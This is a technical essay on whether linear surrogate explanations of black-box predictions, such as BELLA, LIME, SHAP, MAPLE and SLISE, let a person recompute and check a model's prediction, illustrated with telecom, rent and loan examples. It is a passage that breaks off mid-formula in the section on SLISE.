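# Verifiable explanations: linear surrogate models that let a person recompute a black-box prediction

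## What recomputing a prediction checks, and what it leaves unchecked

A machine-learning model takes a list of features describing a case, each with a value, and returns an output. For a phone company's customer, the features might be age, seconds of calls and number of text messages. When the output is a quantity, such as a price or a risk score, the task is called regression. A person can see the outputs of a black-box model, but its workings are either secret or too complex to follow, as with a large neural network or a forest of a hundred decision trees. The model's output for a case x is called the prediction and written f(x).

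Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish two ways to get reasons for a prediction, transparency and explainability. A transparent model is simple and open enough for a person to read directly. Explainability methods use an algorithm to produce an account of the prediction afterwards, sometimes only by querying the model. One such method is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black-box model. A global surrogate must imitate it over all cases, and a local surrogate only near the case being explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, associate global understanding with scientific work and the search for bias, and local understanding with wanting to know why a lender rejected a particular application.

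The plainest surrogate is a linear equation:

$$g(x) = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Each $x_i$ is the value of one feature. Its coefficient $w_i$ is the amount by which the total changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The intercept $w_0$ is the total when every feature equals zero. For example, an invented equation for monthly rent is 300 + 11 × (square metres) − 40 × (kilometres from the centre). For a flat of 50 square metres, two kilometres from the centre, the total is 300 + 550 − 80 = 770. This total, g(x), is the explained value. If the black-box model predicts 790 for the same flat, the difference between the two numbers, called the gap, is 20. The form of the equation does not guarantee that the gap is zero.

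### Verifiability, and one telecom customer

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) gave the name verifiability to "the possibility to compute the explained value from the feature values". Their method, BELLA (Black-box Explanations by Local Linear Approximations), fits a short linear equation to real cases close to the one being explained. Elsewhere the paper refers to computing the "predicted value", which is a stronger claim, because the equation gives the surrogate's value g(x), which may not be close to the black box's prediction f(x).

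Radulovic and colleagues want this property partly so that users can apply an explanation to similar cases. LIME and SHAP, the two most popular methods for explaining single predictions of this kind, score each feature's importance. Radulovic and colleagues object that a user cannot combine those scores with the feature values of a similar case to compute a number, and so cannot see how the explanation would carry over to that case. With an equation in the original features, the user can compute a value for the explained case and then for its neighbours. Radulovic and colleagues say that, among BELLA's competitors, only MAPLE, which relies on randomisation, has this property.

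The paper's worked example comes from the Iranian Churn dataset, which holds 3,150 anonymised customers of a telecommunications company. The black-box model estimates each customer's commercial value to the company. For one customer its prediction is 551 dollars, and BELLA's equation is:

$$y \approx 458.47 + 190.27 \times \text{seconds} - 102.91 \times \text{age} - 480.08 \times \text{freqSMS} - 17.71 \times \text{distNums}$$

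Here "seconds" is call time, "freqSMS" is the number of text messages and "distNums" is the number of different phone numbers the customer called. Radulovic and colleagues standardised the numerical features before fitting, so 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above average. The intercept, which they call the base value, is therefore the equation's result for a customer who is average on all four features. The black-box model might not output this value for such a customer, who may lie well outside the neighbourhood. The explained value for the actual customer is 557.68 dollars, a gap of 6.68 dollars, or about 1.2 percent of the prediction. Radulovic and colleagues report that the computation applies to this customer and 476 others.

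A reader cannot complete this calculation because the paper does not print the customer's four standardised feature values. The reader can work out only that the four terms add up to 557.68 − 458.47 = 99.21, and infinitely many sets of values would give that total. The paper does report that call time raises this customer's predicted value, a below-average age raises it slightly (a negative standardised age times a negative coefficient), and the text messages and distinct numbers lower it.

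The sign of the text-message term is also in doubt, because the coefficient is −480.08 in the equation and +480.08 in the accompanying figure. The authors' remark that the messages pull the value down fits either sign: a minus if the customer texts more than average, a plus if the customer texts less. A plus would be less surprising, since customers pay for messages as they pay for calls, but that is a guess. The choice makes a large difference to anyone applying the equation to a neighbour. For a customer one standard deviation above average on all four features, the equation gives 48.04 dollars with the minus sign and 1,008.20 dollars with the plus.

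The paper therefore does not give readers enough information to verify the example it uses to introduce verifiability. This is a flaw in presentation that printing four more numbers would fix.

### Five claims that a matching sum might seem to support

Suppose the four values were given and the reader's sum came to 557.68. The reader could take this result as confirming any of at least five things: that the arithmetic is right, that the explained value is near the prediction, that the equation holds for similar cases, that the coefficients reflect how the model computes, or that the decision is correct.

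Recomputing the sum confirms that the coefficients, the feature values and the stated total are consistent with one another. This check is limited, but it would expose a misprint like the one in the text-message term, because the wrong sign would put the total off by twice the size of that term.

To check how close the equation's total is to the black-box prediction, a person also needs the prediction itself, 551, which has to come from whoever runs the model. If a company sends its customer the equation and labels the total "our prediction", the customer can add it up correctly and still not know that the total differs from the model's output.

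Some methods remove the gap by construction. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) require the equation to reproduce the prediction exactly at the explained case, a condition they call anchoring. In their experiments, LIME systematically missed the prediction at the explained case and MAPLE frequently did. Their example of anchoring is a loan applicant with a predicted interest rate of 8 percent. Each feature is +1 if a condition holds and −1 if it does not. The applicant's debts are at most 30 percent of income (+1), but the credit history is shorter than ten years (−1). With coefficients of −0.03 and −0.11 and no intercept, the sum is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08, which exactly matches the prediction.

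For a neighbour with equally low debts and a long credit history, the same equation gives −0.03 − 0.11 = −0.14, an interest rate of minus 14 percent. Koriche and colleagues made the numbers up to show how contributions add, so this result doesn't count against their method, but it does show that an exact match at one point does little to constrain the equation. Coefficients of +0.05 and −0.03 also give the applicant 8 percent, and they give the neighbour a believable 2 percent. Any pair in which the first coefficient exceeds the second by 0.08 gives the applicant the same rate, so a person who checks only the explained case cannot tell these equations apart.

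Requiring an equation to match the prediction at the explained case can worsen its fit to nearby cases, because it leaves less freedom to fit them. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes had a lower average error over sampled cases than their own anchored equations. Based on their measurements, they attribute this to LIME not having to match the prediction at the explained case.

To check whether the equation holds for similar cases, the user therefore has to take a neighbour's feature values, compute the total and compare it with the black-box model's prediction for that neighbour. Radulovic and colleagues had this use in mind, and it makes a recomputable equation worth having because the equation can fail the test. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that if people are to contest automated decisions, explanations must rest on "falsifiable propositions".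 "For customers like this one, the value is about 458 plus these four terms" is such a proposition, provided that somebody has specified which customers count as similar and how much error "about" allows.

BELLA fitted the equation to 476 other telecom customers. The computation "applies" to them only in the sense that they were used in the fit, and some of their totals may be more than 7 dollars from the prediction. Across the dataset, BELLA's equations have a root-mean-square error of about 24 dollars when the black-box model is a neural network. Similar customers left out of the fit would provide a harder test. The 476 customers are also only about 15 percent of the dataset, so the equation may not work for most customers. Radulovic and colleagues worry that users will mistake a local equation for a general rule, and they see no remedy except educating people beforehand.

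Recomputing a prediction does even less to check a claim about how the model computes. BELLA acknowledges that, as far as anyone can tell afterwards, "the model may just as well have thrown a dice". It infers only that if many cases with similar feature values receive similar predictions, those features may have contributed. That is reasonable, but a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model uses would pass the same test. BELLA's equation also cannot report a model's inner steps because the method never queries the black-box model. It needs only a table of cases with a number attached to each, and the paper points out that it would work equally well on observed house prices, which no model produced. A person could recompute the equation's result in that case too.

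The BELLA paper includes one test on a model whose workings were known, an ordinary linear regression used in place of the black box. On average, BELLA's explanations included 85.12 percent of the regression's five most important features. This is some evidence that the equations pick up what a model has learned. But a linear model is the easiest kind for a linear surrogate to imitate, and the test checked only which features appeared, not whether their coefficients were right. There is reason to be cautious about coefficients because, as Lipton points out, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A short surrogate leaves features out on purpose, so the signs of its coefficients can reverse in the same way.

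Finally, recomputing a prediction doesn't check whether it is a sound basis for a decision. The telecom sum compares two calculated numbers, and neither is checked against the customer's real value to the company. If the black-box model is badly wrong about this customer, a good surrogate is wrong by nearly the same amount. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. A faithful local equation for one of these patients would contain a negative term for asthma. A doctor could add up the terms and find that the total agreed with the model, but this wouldn't show that the prediction was unsafe to act on. Radulovic and colleagues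 accept that BELLA reproduces any bias in the data or the model, and count this in its favour because the bias at least becomes visible. But to notice it, a reader has to look at the coefficients and know enough to find one suspicious, because the totals can agree even when the model is biased.

### Simulating a model, checking its answer, proving an explanation

Three other ideas in the literature sound much like verifiability.

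One is simulatability. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses nearly the same definition. It applies to the model that makes the decision, so a customer who works through BELLA's four terms has simulated only the surrogate. The black-box model that produced the 551 remains as opaque as before. Lipton adds that a linear model with enough features is not simulatable either, so even the surrogate may not be simulatable.

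Doshi-Velez and Kim turned the idea into an experiment called forward simulation, in which a person sees an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, even if that output is wrong. The experimenter has to hide the output from the person. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study that withheld the AI's classification throughout its 20 test trials, since participants could otherwise have read the answer off the screen. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) makes the related criticism that many explanations give the output away, which makes the task trivial. A linear equation gives it away almost completely, because a person can multiply and add without understanding anything about the model. Recomputing the explained case with the prediction visible is closer to verifying a suggested response, a task that Lage, Chen and colleagues tested separately from simulation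 in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses "verify" in a different sense, to mean finding out whether an answer is correct. Its main example is a maze in which an AI says there is a way through and highlights a path. Finding the path might take an exhaustive search, but a person can easily trace it and see that it reaches the exit. Fok and Weld argue that coefficients describe how a decision was made but typically don't let a person check whether it is right. They tabulate 29 tasks from earlier studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. In five of these, maze solving and four kinds of question answering, the explanations let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, which include predictions of income, reoffending and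 apartment prices, only three showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's recommendation and confidence score produced it without any explanation. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the published results, so the table is consistent with their theory but is only a weak test of it. The distinction between the two senses still holds, since BELLA's equation for the telecom customer is verifiable in BELLA's sense but hardly at all in Fok and Weld's, because nothing in it lets the reader find out what the customer is worth.

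A solver can prove more than a person can check by hand. It is usually used to prove an abductive explanation, which *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) defines as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's classification however the remaining features vary. A program translates the model and its prediction into logical formulas, then searches for a counterexample, a case that shares those feature values but receives a different class. If the search is complete and finds none, the explanation holds for every possible case. The proof requires access to the model's internals, which someone with only a black-box prediction lacks. The explanations also tend to be long. In a loan example by Koriche and colleagues, guaranteeing approval might require six fixed conditions, while two conditions would leave a 2 percent chance of a different decision.

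Methods that look for such sufficient sets by sampling are faster but much less reliable. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared two of them with a method that proves its results and found that at most 25 percent of the sampled explanations were sufficient. A person who tries BELLA's equation on ten neighbouring customers is also sampling. One bad miss refutes the claim that the equation holds for all 476 neighbours, but ten good matches leave the other 466 untested.

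## Writing the equation in features and units a person can fill in

To compute a value for a new case, a person needs a number for each feature and a coefficient to multiply it by. An invented equation for monthly rent provides both:

$$\text{rent} = 550 + 7.5 \times \text{area} - 20 \times \text{distance}$$

Area is in square metres, and distance is in kilometres from the city centre. A flat of 80 square metres at 2 km comes to 550 + 600 − 40 = 1,110. A neighbouring flat of 70 square metres at 3 km comes to 550 + 525 − 60 = 1,015. LIME and SHAP also explain a prediction as a sum of terms, but in their usual form neither lets a person substitute new values such as 70 square metres and 3 km.

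### LIME's yes/no features

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME mainly for text and images. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words and that a person couldn't fill in by hand. LIME therefore describes the explained case with what the paper calls an interpretable representation, a list of ones and zeros that record whether each word is present or each patch of the image is visible. LIME changes some of the ones to zeros, collects the model's output for each altered version, and fits a linear equation that predicts the output from the ones and zeros. A person can fill in the equation for a text by checking which words it contains. However, the equation has terms only for words in the explained text, so it ignores any other words in a new text.

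By default, LIME treats tables of numbers in the same way, and loses more information there. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the steps. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. It draws new cases from the bins and recodes each value as 1 if it falls in the same bin as the explained case's value, and 0 if it doesn't. It then fits the equation to these codes. The explained case's own codes are all 1, so the equation's output for it is the intercept plus all the coefficients.

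Suppose that the top quarter of flats by size starts at 74 square metres and the nearest quarter lies within 3 km of the centre. For the flat of 80 square metres at 2 km, LIME might then produce this equation (also invented):

$$\text{rent} \approx 800 + 230 \times [\text{area above 74}] + 80 \times [\text{distance at most 3}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the total is again 1,110. The neighbour of 70 square metres at 3 km gets 800 + 80 = 880. A flat of 30 square metres at the same distance also gets 880, while one of 200 square metres gets 1,110. A zero shows only that the value is in another bin, not whether that bin is higher or lower or how far away it is. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the coefficients depend on the explained case only through the bins it falls in. If LIME separately explained flats of 80 and 200 square metres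 at the same distance from the centre, it would produce the same equation for both, apart from sampling noise.

A person can insert a neighbour's values into LIME's model, so Radulovic and colleagues overstate their objection when they write in the BELLA paper that there is "no way" to do this. LIME gives the range next to each coefficient and stores the intercept. The person can code each value as one if it falls within its range and zero if it doesn't, then add the intercept and the coefficients of the values coded one. The BELLA paper's comparison of coverage also treats LIME's explanation as applying to every case whose values fall within its ranges. But the equation gives all of those cases the same total, so it is a poor tool for seeing how a prediction changes from one case to the next.

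The LIME package also has a setting that turns the bins off, according to its documentation. The source code, copied in Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, then standardises the numerical features and fits the line to the standardised values, as BELLA does. *bLIMEy* states more generally that a surrogate for tabular data can do without the yes/no representation, though *bLIMEy* (2019) adds that the number of features then needs to be reduced in some other way. The existing tool PiML already does this. Its *LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation)* shows a LIME explanation of bicycle rentals with a regression coefficient for each feature, and has an option to show the coefficients on the original scale.

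A person can easily insert the wrong numbers even with the right equation. Lightrun's *Extracting Local Model Coef_* reproduces a 2018 exchange in which a user of LIME multiplied credit data by the weights, added the intercept and never got the value that LIME reported. LIME's author replied with a corrected sum that used the scaled feature values instead of the raw ones, put 1 for each categorical feature, and matched each weight to its feature by number, because LIME lists weights by size. The user's total then matched LIME's.

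### SHAP's contributions

SHAP explains a prediction by dividing its difference from the model's average prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define a feature's contribution as the change in the expected prediction when the feature's value becomes known. That change can depend on which other features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be revealed. The average prediction and the contributions add up exactly to the explained prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

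Suppose the model is the rent equation, the average flat has 60 square metres and lies 5 km out, and area and distance are independent. SHAP then reports a base value of 900, plus 150 for area and 60 for distance, for a total of 1,110. This list contains no coefficients that a person could multiply by 70 or by 3. SHAP's explanation is also a linear equation, but its variables are 1 for a feature whose value is known and 0 for one whose value is unknown. Setting the area variable to 0 gives 960, the expected rent of a flat of unknown size at 2 km.

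A reader might try to work back to a coefficient. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, each contribution equals the coefficient times the difference between the value and its mean. Anyone who knows that the mean area is 60 can therefore compute 150 ÷ (80 − 60) = 7.5. (The formula as printed also sets the base value equal to the model's intercept. Here that would be 550, and the total would be 760. It is correct only if the features already average zero.)

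On a curved model, the same division gives a coefficient that doesn't hold for nearby inputs. Suppose the predicted rent is one tenth of the squared area, and areas have a mean of 60 square metres and a standard deviation of 20. The average predicted rent is then 400. A flat of 80 square metres has a predicted rent of 640, so its area contributes 240, or 12 for each square metre above the mean. Using 12 as the coefficient gives 520 for a flat of 70 square metres, but the model predicts 490. For a flat of exactly average size, the contribution is −40, which no coefficient can reproduce because the flat's difference from the mean is zero.

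Summing the contributions is also a weak check, because many different lists have the same total. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that contributions are always relative to a reference, such as the average case, a case of all zeros or a sample of training data. If the reference is a flat of 40 square metres at 5 km, the rent example becomes 750 + 300 + 60. The total is still 1,110, but area's contribution has doubled. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes such numbers to state the reference and the other assumptions behind them.

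### Which explanations a person can recompute

The BELLA paper's claim holds for SHAP. A person can add up SHAP's contributions, but the sum doesn't start from the feature values. For LIME, the claim is a fair criticism of the default setting, not the method itself.

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, describe MAPLE, which fits a weighted linear regression to the features themselves, plus a constant. Their definition of simulatable also requires that a person can say what each calculation means. This requirement matters because an equation in features that nobody understands is no easier to fill in than one in word embeddings.

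| Explanation | Sum the contributions | Insert the explained case's values | Insert a neighbour's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, default | Yes | Yes, as all ones | Only as "same bin" or "different bin" |
| LIME, bins switched off | Yes | Yes, after standardising | Yes for numbers; categories only as "same" or "different" |
| SHAP | Yes, and the total equals the prediction | No | No |
| MAPLE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
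| BELLA | Yes | Yes, after standardising | Yes, after standardising |

For every method except SHAP, the equation's total can still differ from the black box's prediction, and how well the equation fits a nearby case depends on how the method chose and weighted the cases used to fit it.

### From standardised to raw units

A phone company's customer is unlikely to know the standardised values that BELLA's equation uses. But standardising is easy to undo, unlike sorting into bins, because each standardised value corresponds to exactly one original value.

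Let $b_i$ be the coefficient of a standardised feature, $m_i$ the feature's mean and $s_i$ its standard deviation. The standardised value is $(x_i - m_i)/s_i$, and putting this into the equation gives

$$b_0 + \sum_i b_i\,\frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i} = \Big(b_0 - \sum_i \frac{b_i m_i}{s_i}\Big) + \sum_i \frac{b_i}{s_i}\,x_i$$

So each coefficient has to be divided by its feature's standard deviation. The new intercept is the old one minus each new coefficient times its feature's mean.

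The rent equation could have started out in standardised form as

$$\text{rent} = 900 + 150\,z_{\text{area}} - 60\,z_{\text{distance}}$$

where area has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 square metres, and distance has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 km. The new coefficients are 150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 and −60 ÷ 3 = −20. The new intercept is 900 − 7.5 × 60 + 20 × 5 = 550. The flat of 80 square metres at 2 km is one standard deviation above average in area and one below in distance, so the standardised equation gives 900 + 150 + 60 = 1,110, the same as the raw one.

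The means and standard deviations have to be the ones used for standardising, which usually come from the whole dataset, not the neighbourhood. If the outputs were standardised too, the total has to be multiplied by their standard deviation and then added to their mean. Some transformations leave the person with more work. If the equation uses the logarithm of income, for instance, no division will turn it into an equation in income, so the form needs a line for the logarithm or a table to look it up in.

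Raw units make the sum easier but the equation harder to interpret. The earlier intercept, 900, was the rent of an average flat, whereas the new one, 550, is the rent of a flat with no floor area in the exact centre of the city. The contributions also become harder to interpret. In PiML's bicycle example, the explained hour is 11 in the morning, close to the average hour, so the hour makes a large contribution when measured from zero and almost none when measured from the mean. A provider can keep both advantages by printing the equation as 900 + 7.5 × (area − 60) − 20 × (distance − 5), although the reader then has to do two subtractions.

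With raw units, the coefficients also no longer show which feature matters more. Distance has the larger coefficient, 20 against 7.5, only because one kilometre is a bigger change in distance than one square metre is in area. A difference of one standard deviation changes the rent by 60 for distance and by 150 for area. In a GitHub discussion, LIME's author gave comparable weights as the reason for scaling the data. A provider who wants readers to be able to calculate the prediction and compare features should print the raw equation and list the effect of one standard deviation separately.

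SHAP's contributions stay the same whichever units the model takes. They are based on Shapley values from game theory, which don't change when a single input is transformed, according to SHAP's *Explaining a model that uses standardized features*. For example, area contributes 150 to the flat's rent whether the model receives 80 square metres or a standardised 1.

### Categories

A category such as the type of heating has no number to insert. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which BELLA also uses. Each category gets its own column, with 1 for the cases that belong to it and 0 for the rest. If gas, electric and district heating each have a coefficient, though, the equation isn't unique. Adding 10 to all three coefficients and subtracting 10 from the intercept changes no total, because every flat has exactly one type of heating. Leaving out one column settles the matter, and the category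 without a column becomes the reference category. With gas as the reference, the invented rent equation might become

$$\text{rent} = 550 + 7.5 \times \text{area} - 20 \times \text{distance} + 40 \times \text{district} - 25 \times \text{electric}$$

The flat of 80 square metres at 2 km now costs 1,110 with gas, 1,150 with district heating and 1,085 with electric. The coefficient of 40 is the difference between district heating and gas, so a reader who isn't told that gas is the reference can add up correctly and still misunderstand it. If a method that shortens equations drops only the column for electric heating, electric flats get the same rent as gas flats, and the form should show this with a line such as "gas or electric: add 0".

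Some packages instead encode a category relative to the explained case, as 1 if it matches that case's category and 0 otherwise. LIME does this even with its bins switched off, and the R Project's documentation of a similar local surrogate gives the same rule. If the explained flat has gas heating, the equation has one heating term, for gas, and gives the same total for two otherwise identical flats with electric and district heating. Anyone who wants to compare those two flats needs an equation with a separate term for each type of heating.

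### Probabilities and log-odds

When the black-box model is a classifier, the number to explain is usually the probability of one class. A linear equation has no upper or lower limit, so its total can be below 0 or above 1. Suppose a surrogate calculates the probability that a lender approves a loan as 0.10 + 0.02 × income in thousands. An applicant with an income of 35,000 gets 0.80, but one with 50,000 gets 1.10. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, point out that this may confuse a reader who expects a number between 0 and 1. They use regression trees as surrogates. A tree's output stays in that range because it is an average of the probabilities the tree was fitted to, but the reader no longer has an equation to fill in. A provider could also keep the equation and replace totals below 0 with 0 and totals above 1 with 1, as long as the instructions include that step.

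The other remedy is to fit the equation to the log-odds. For a probability $p$ this is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. Every total $L$ then corresponds to a valid probability, $1/(1+e^{-L})$. Few people can work that out by hand, so the equation needs a conversion table:

| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
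| Probability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

An invented log-odds equation for the loan is −2.3 + 0.1 × income in thousands. An income of 35,000 gives log-odds of 1.2, or a probability of about 0.77, and an income of 50,000 gives 2.7, or about 0.94. The drawback is that a coefficient no longer has a fixed effect on the probability. Raising income from 35,000 to 45,000 adds 13 percentage points, but the next 10,000 adds only 6. A customer who wants to know the effect of a pay rise has to calculate both totals and look up both probabilities.

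Another problem with log-odds is that they are infinite when a probability is exactly 0 or 1, which can happen when all the trees in a forest agree. Anyone fitting a straight line to the log-odds has to cap such probabilities first. A cap of 0.99 gives log-odds of 4.6 and a cap of 0.999 gives 6.9, so the choice affects the coefficients and the documentation should state it. LIME's classification mode works with probabilities and warns the user if the class scores don't add up to 1. To get an equation for log-odds, a user can instead treat the model as a regression model that outputs log-odds.

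The scale matters for summed contributions too. For problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey apply their framework to the model's raw score for one class, before the model converts its scores into probabilities. The contributions add up to that score, which the reader can't convert to a probability without the scores of the other classes. If an equation instead gives the probability of a single class, and that probability is 0.5 or less, Sokol and Flach note that the reader can't tell whether another class is more likely or whether several less likely ones share the remainder.

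## Choosing the neighbouring cases and fitting the coefficients

The features and the scale determine the form of the equation, but its coefficients depend on which cases go into the fit and how much weight each one gets. In the earlier example, the model's predicted rent is one tenth of the squared floor area, and the explained flat has 80 square metres. A straight line fitted to all the city's flats, the wide line, has a slope of 12 per square metre if the areas are spread symmetrically around their mean. A line fitted only to flats very close to 80 square metres, the narrow line, has a slope of 16. Both lines match the model's prediction of 640 for the explained flat. For a flat of 70 square metres, the narrow line misses the model's prediction by 10 and the wide line by 30. For a flat of 40 square metres, the wide line gives exactly the model's 160, while the narrow line gives a rent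 of zero.

### LIME: made-up cases, weighted by distance

LIME perturbs the explained case a few thousand times to create its neighbours, and the closest ones count most in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the equation $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z$ is a perturbed case and $z'$ is the same case coded in ones and zeros. The sum adds the squared differences between the model's output and the equation's, each multiplied by a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that falls as the distance $D$ from the explained case grows. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. With a width of 1, the weight is 0.78 at distance 0.5, 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The term $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper it is infinite for any equation with more than $K$ terms,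 which limits the equation to $K$ terms.

Finding the best $K$ features would take too long, so LIME selects $K$ features with the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits a least-squares regression using only those features. If the user turns feature selection off, the software for tables uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero by penalising their squares. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the default penalty of 1 makes virtually no difference to a fit on the default 5,000 cases, but a penalty of 1,000 visibly shrinks the coefficients.

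Perturbation can generate as many cases as the fit needs, even where real data are sparse. But each explanation requires thousands of queries to the black box, which an outsider may not be able to make, and some of the perturbed cases may be impossible.

The width is the hardest setting to choose. By default, LIME's distance for tables depends only on how many features have moved to a different bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, in a formula that divides by $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. A perturbed case that falls in a different bin from the explained case on every feature still has a weight of $e^{-1/1.5}$, or about 0.51. The least similar cases therefore count about half as much as the most similar, so the weights do little to make the explanation local.

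### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME returns when the black-box model is a linear equation, so that the right answer is known. They studied a simplified version of LIME that keeps the bins but weights each perturbed case by its actual distance. As the number of perturbed cases grows, each of LIME's coefficients approaches a fixed multiple of the model's coefficient for that feature. Features the model ignores get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise.

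However, the multiple differs between features. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, with a width of 1, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero and the first was still nonzero. A person reading that explanation would conclude that the model ignores $x_2$. The multiple depends on the width and on where the explained value lies within its bin, and for some positions one particular width makes it exactly zero. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

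Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyses the software's default weights. With these weights, the width no longer affects the surrogate's coefficients if the model is linear. Each surrogate coefficient equals the model's coefficient for that feature times the difference between the feature's average value in the explained case's bin and its average over the other bins. Suppose the four bins for floor area have averages of 36, 54, 67 and 83 square metres, and the model adds 7.5 per square metre. A flat in the top bin gets a coefficient of 7.5 × (83 − 52.3), or 230.

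The number of bins can also hide a feature's effect. With four bins, a flat just below the middle of the range falls in the second bin and gets −60 for its area, while a flat one square metre larger falls in the third and gets +70. With five bins of evenly spread areas, both flats would fall in the central bin, and the coefficient would be about zero because the average prediction in that bin equals the average across the other four. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect with a linear model of ten features, where changing the number of bins from four to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

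For models that aren't linear, the width matters again. In an experiment on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew. All coefficients shrink to zero as the width does, so *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths and describes the default as satisfactory. A large width helps avoid empty explanations, but it also makes the equation much less local, and locality was the reason for fitting it.

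Switching off the bins doesn't solve this. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME without bins to explain a random forest, again on wine data, and every coefficient was zero at a width of 0.1. LIME draws its perturbed cases first and weights them afterwards, so with a very small width nearly all the weight falls on the explained case, and a single point can't determine a slope. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the perturbed cases at a distance comparable to the width and weight them equally. As the width shrinks, the coefficients then approach the model's gradient, the rate at which the prediction changes with each feature at the explained case.

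A very local equation works for smooth models. The output of a random forest changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a very local equation would correctly show that tiny changes make no difference. Gaudel and colleagues suggest using a wider neighbourhood for such models, or rules instead of an equation.

### MAPLE: real cases, weighted by a random forest

MAPLE fits its equation to real training cases and leaves the choice of neighbours to a random forest. Each tree in the forest sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about their feature values. To explain a black-box model, Plumb and colleagues train the forest to predict that model's outputs. A training case $x_i$ then gains weight from every tree that puts it in the same leaf as the explained case $x$:

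$$w(x_i,x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{c_m(x_i,x)}{n_m(x)}$$

$M$ is the number of trees, $c_m$ is 1 if tree $m$ puts both cases in the same leaf and 0 otherwise, and $n_m$ is the number of training cases in that leaf. Suppose there are two trees, and the flat being explained shares its leaf with five training flats in one tree and ten in the other. A training flat in both leaves gets a weight of (1/5 + 1/10)/2 = 0.15. One in only the smaller leaf gets 0.10, and one in neither gets 0. MAPLE uses these weights in a least-squares regression on the original features.

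The forest splits mainly on features that affect the prediction, so a feature the model ignores has little influence on which cases count as neighbours. The width of the neighbourhood also adapts by itself, so nobody has to choose it. The neighbours are close where the predictions change steeply, because the leaves there are small, and more spread out where the predictions hardly change.

However, MAPLE's coefficients can miss a nearby step in the model's predictions. Suppose the predicted rent drops by 200 at exactly one kilometre from a station and doesn't otherwise depend on the distance. The trees split at the step, so for a flat at 900 metres, nearly all of MAPLE's neighbours lie within the kilometre and the distance gets a coefficient near zero. A person would wrongly infer that the predicted rent would be the same 200 metres further out. Plumb and colleagues propose plotting the neighbours'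 values for each feature. If the explained case sits at the edge of its neighbours instead of in the middle, there is probably a step nearby.

MAPLE chooses its features once for the whole dataset. It ranks them by how much they improve the first split of each tree, then keeps the number of top-ranked features that predicts best on held-out cases. This procedure does not favour short equations. On a communities dataset with 103 features, MAPLE kept 54 on average, more than most people would want to add up.

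Plumb and colleagues also tested how well the equations predicted a black-box model's output for points scattered around the explained case. For points very close to the case, MAPLE had a smaller error than LIME on seven of eight datasets. When the points were scattered more widely, LIME did significantly better on the three datasets with the most features. They consider that wider area too large to call local, but someone who wants to apply an equation to fairly different customers might disagree.

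### SLISE: as many real cases as possible within a tolerance

Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining any black box model using real data*, use a method called SLISE that also works with real cases but has no measure of distance. The user sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and SLISE looks for the equation that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the black-box prediction for as many cases as possible. It treats the remaining cases as outliers and ignores them. Writing $r_i$ for the difference between prediction and equation at case $i$, it minimises

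$$\sum_{i:\;|r_i|\le\varepsilon}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{n}-\varepsilon^2\right)+\text{penalties on the size of the coefficients}$$

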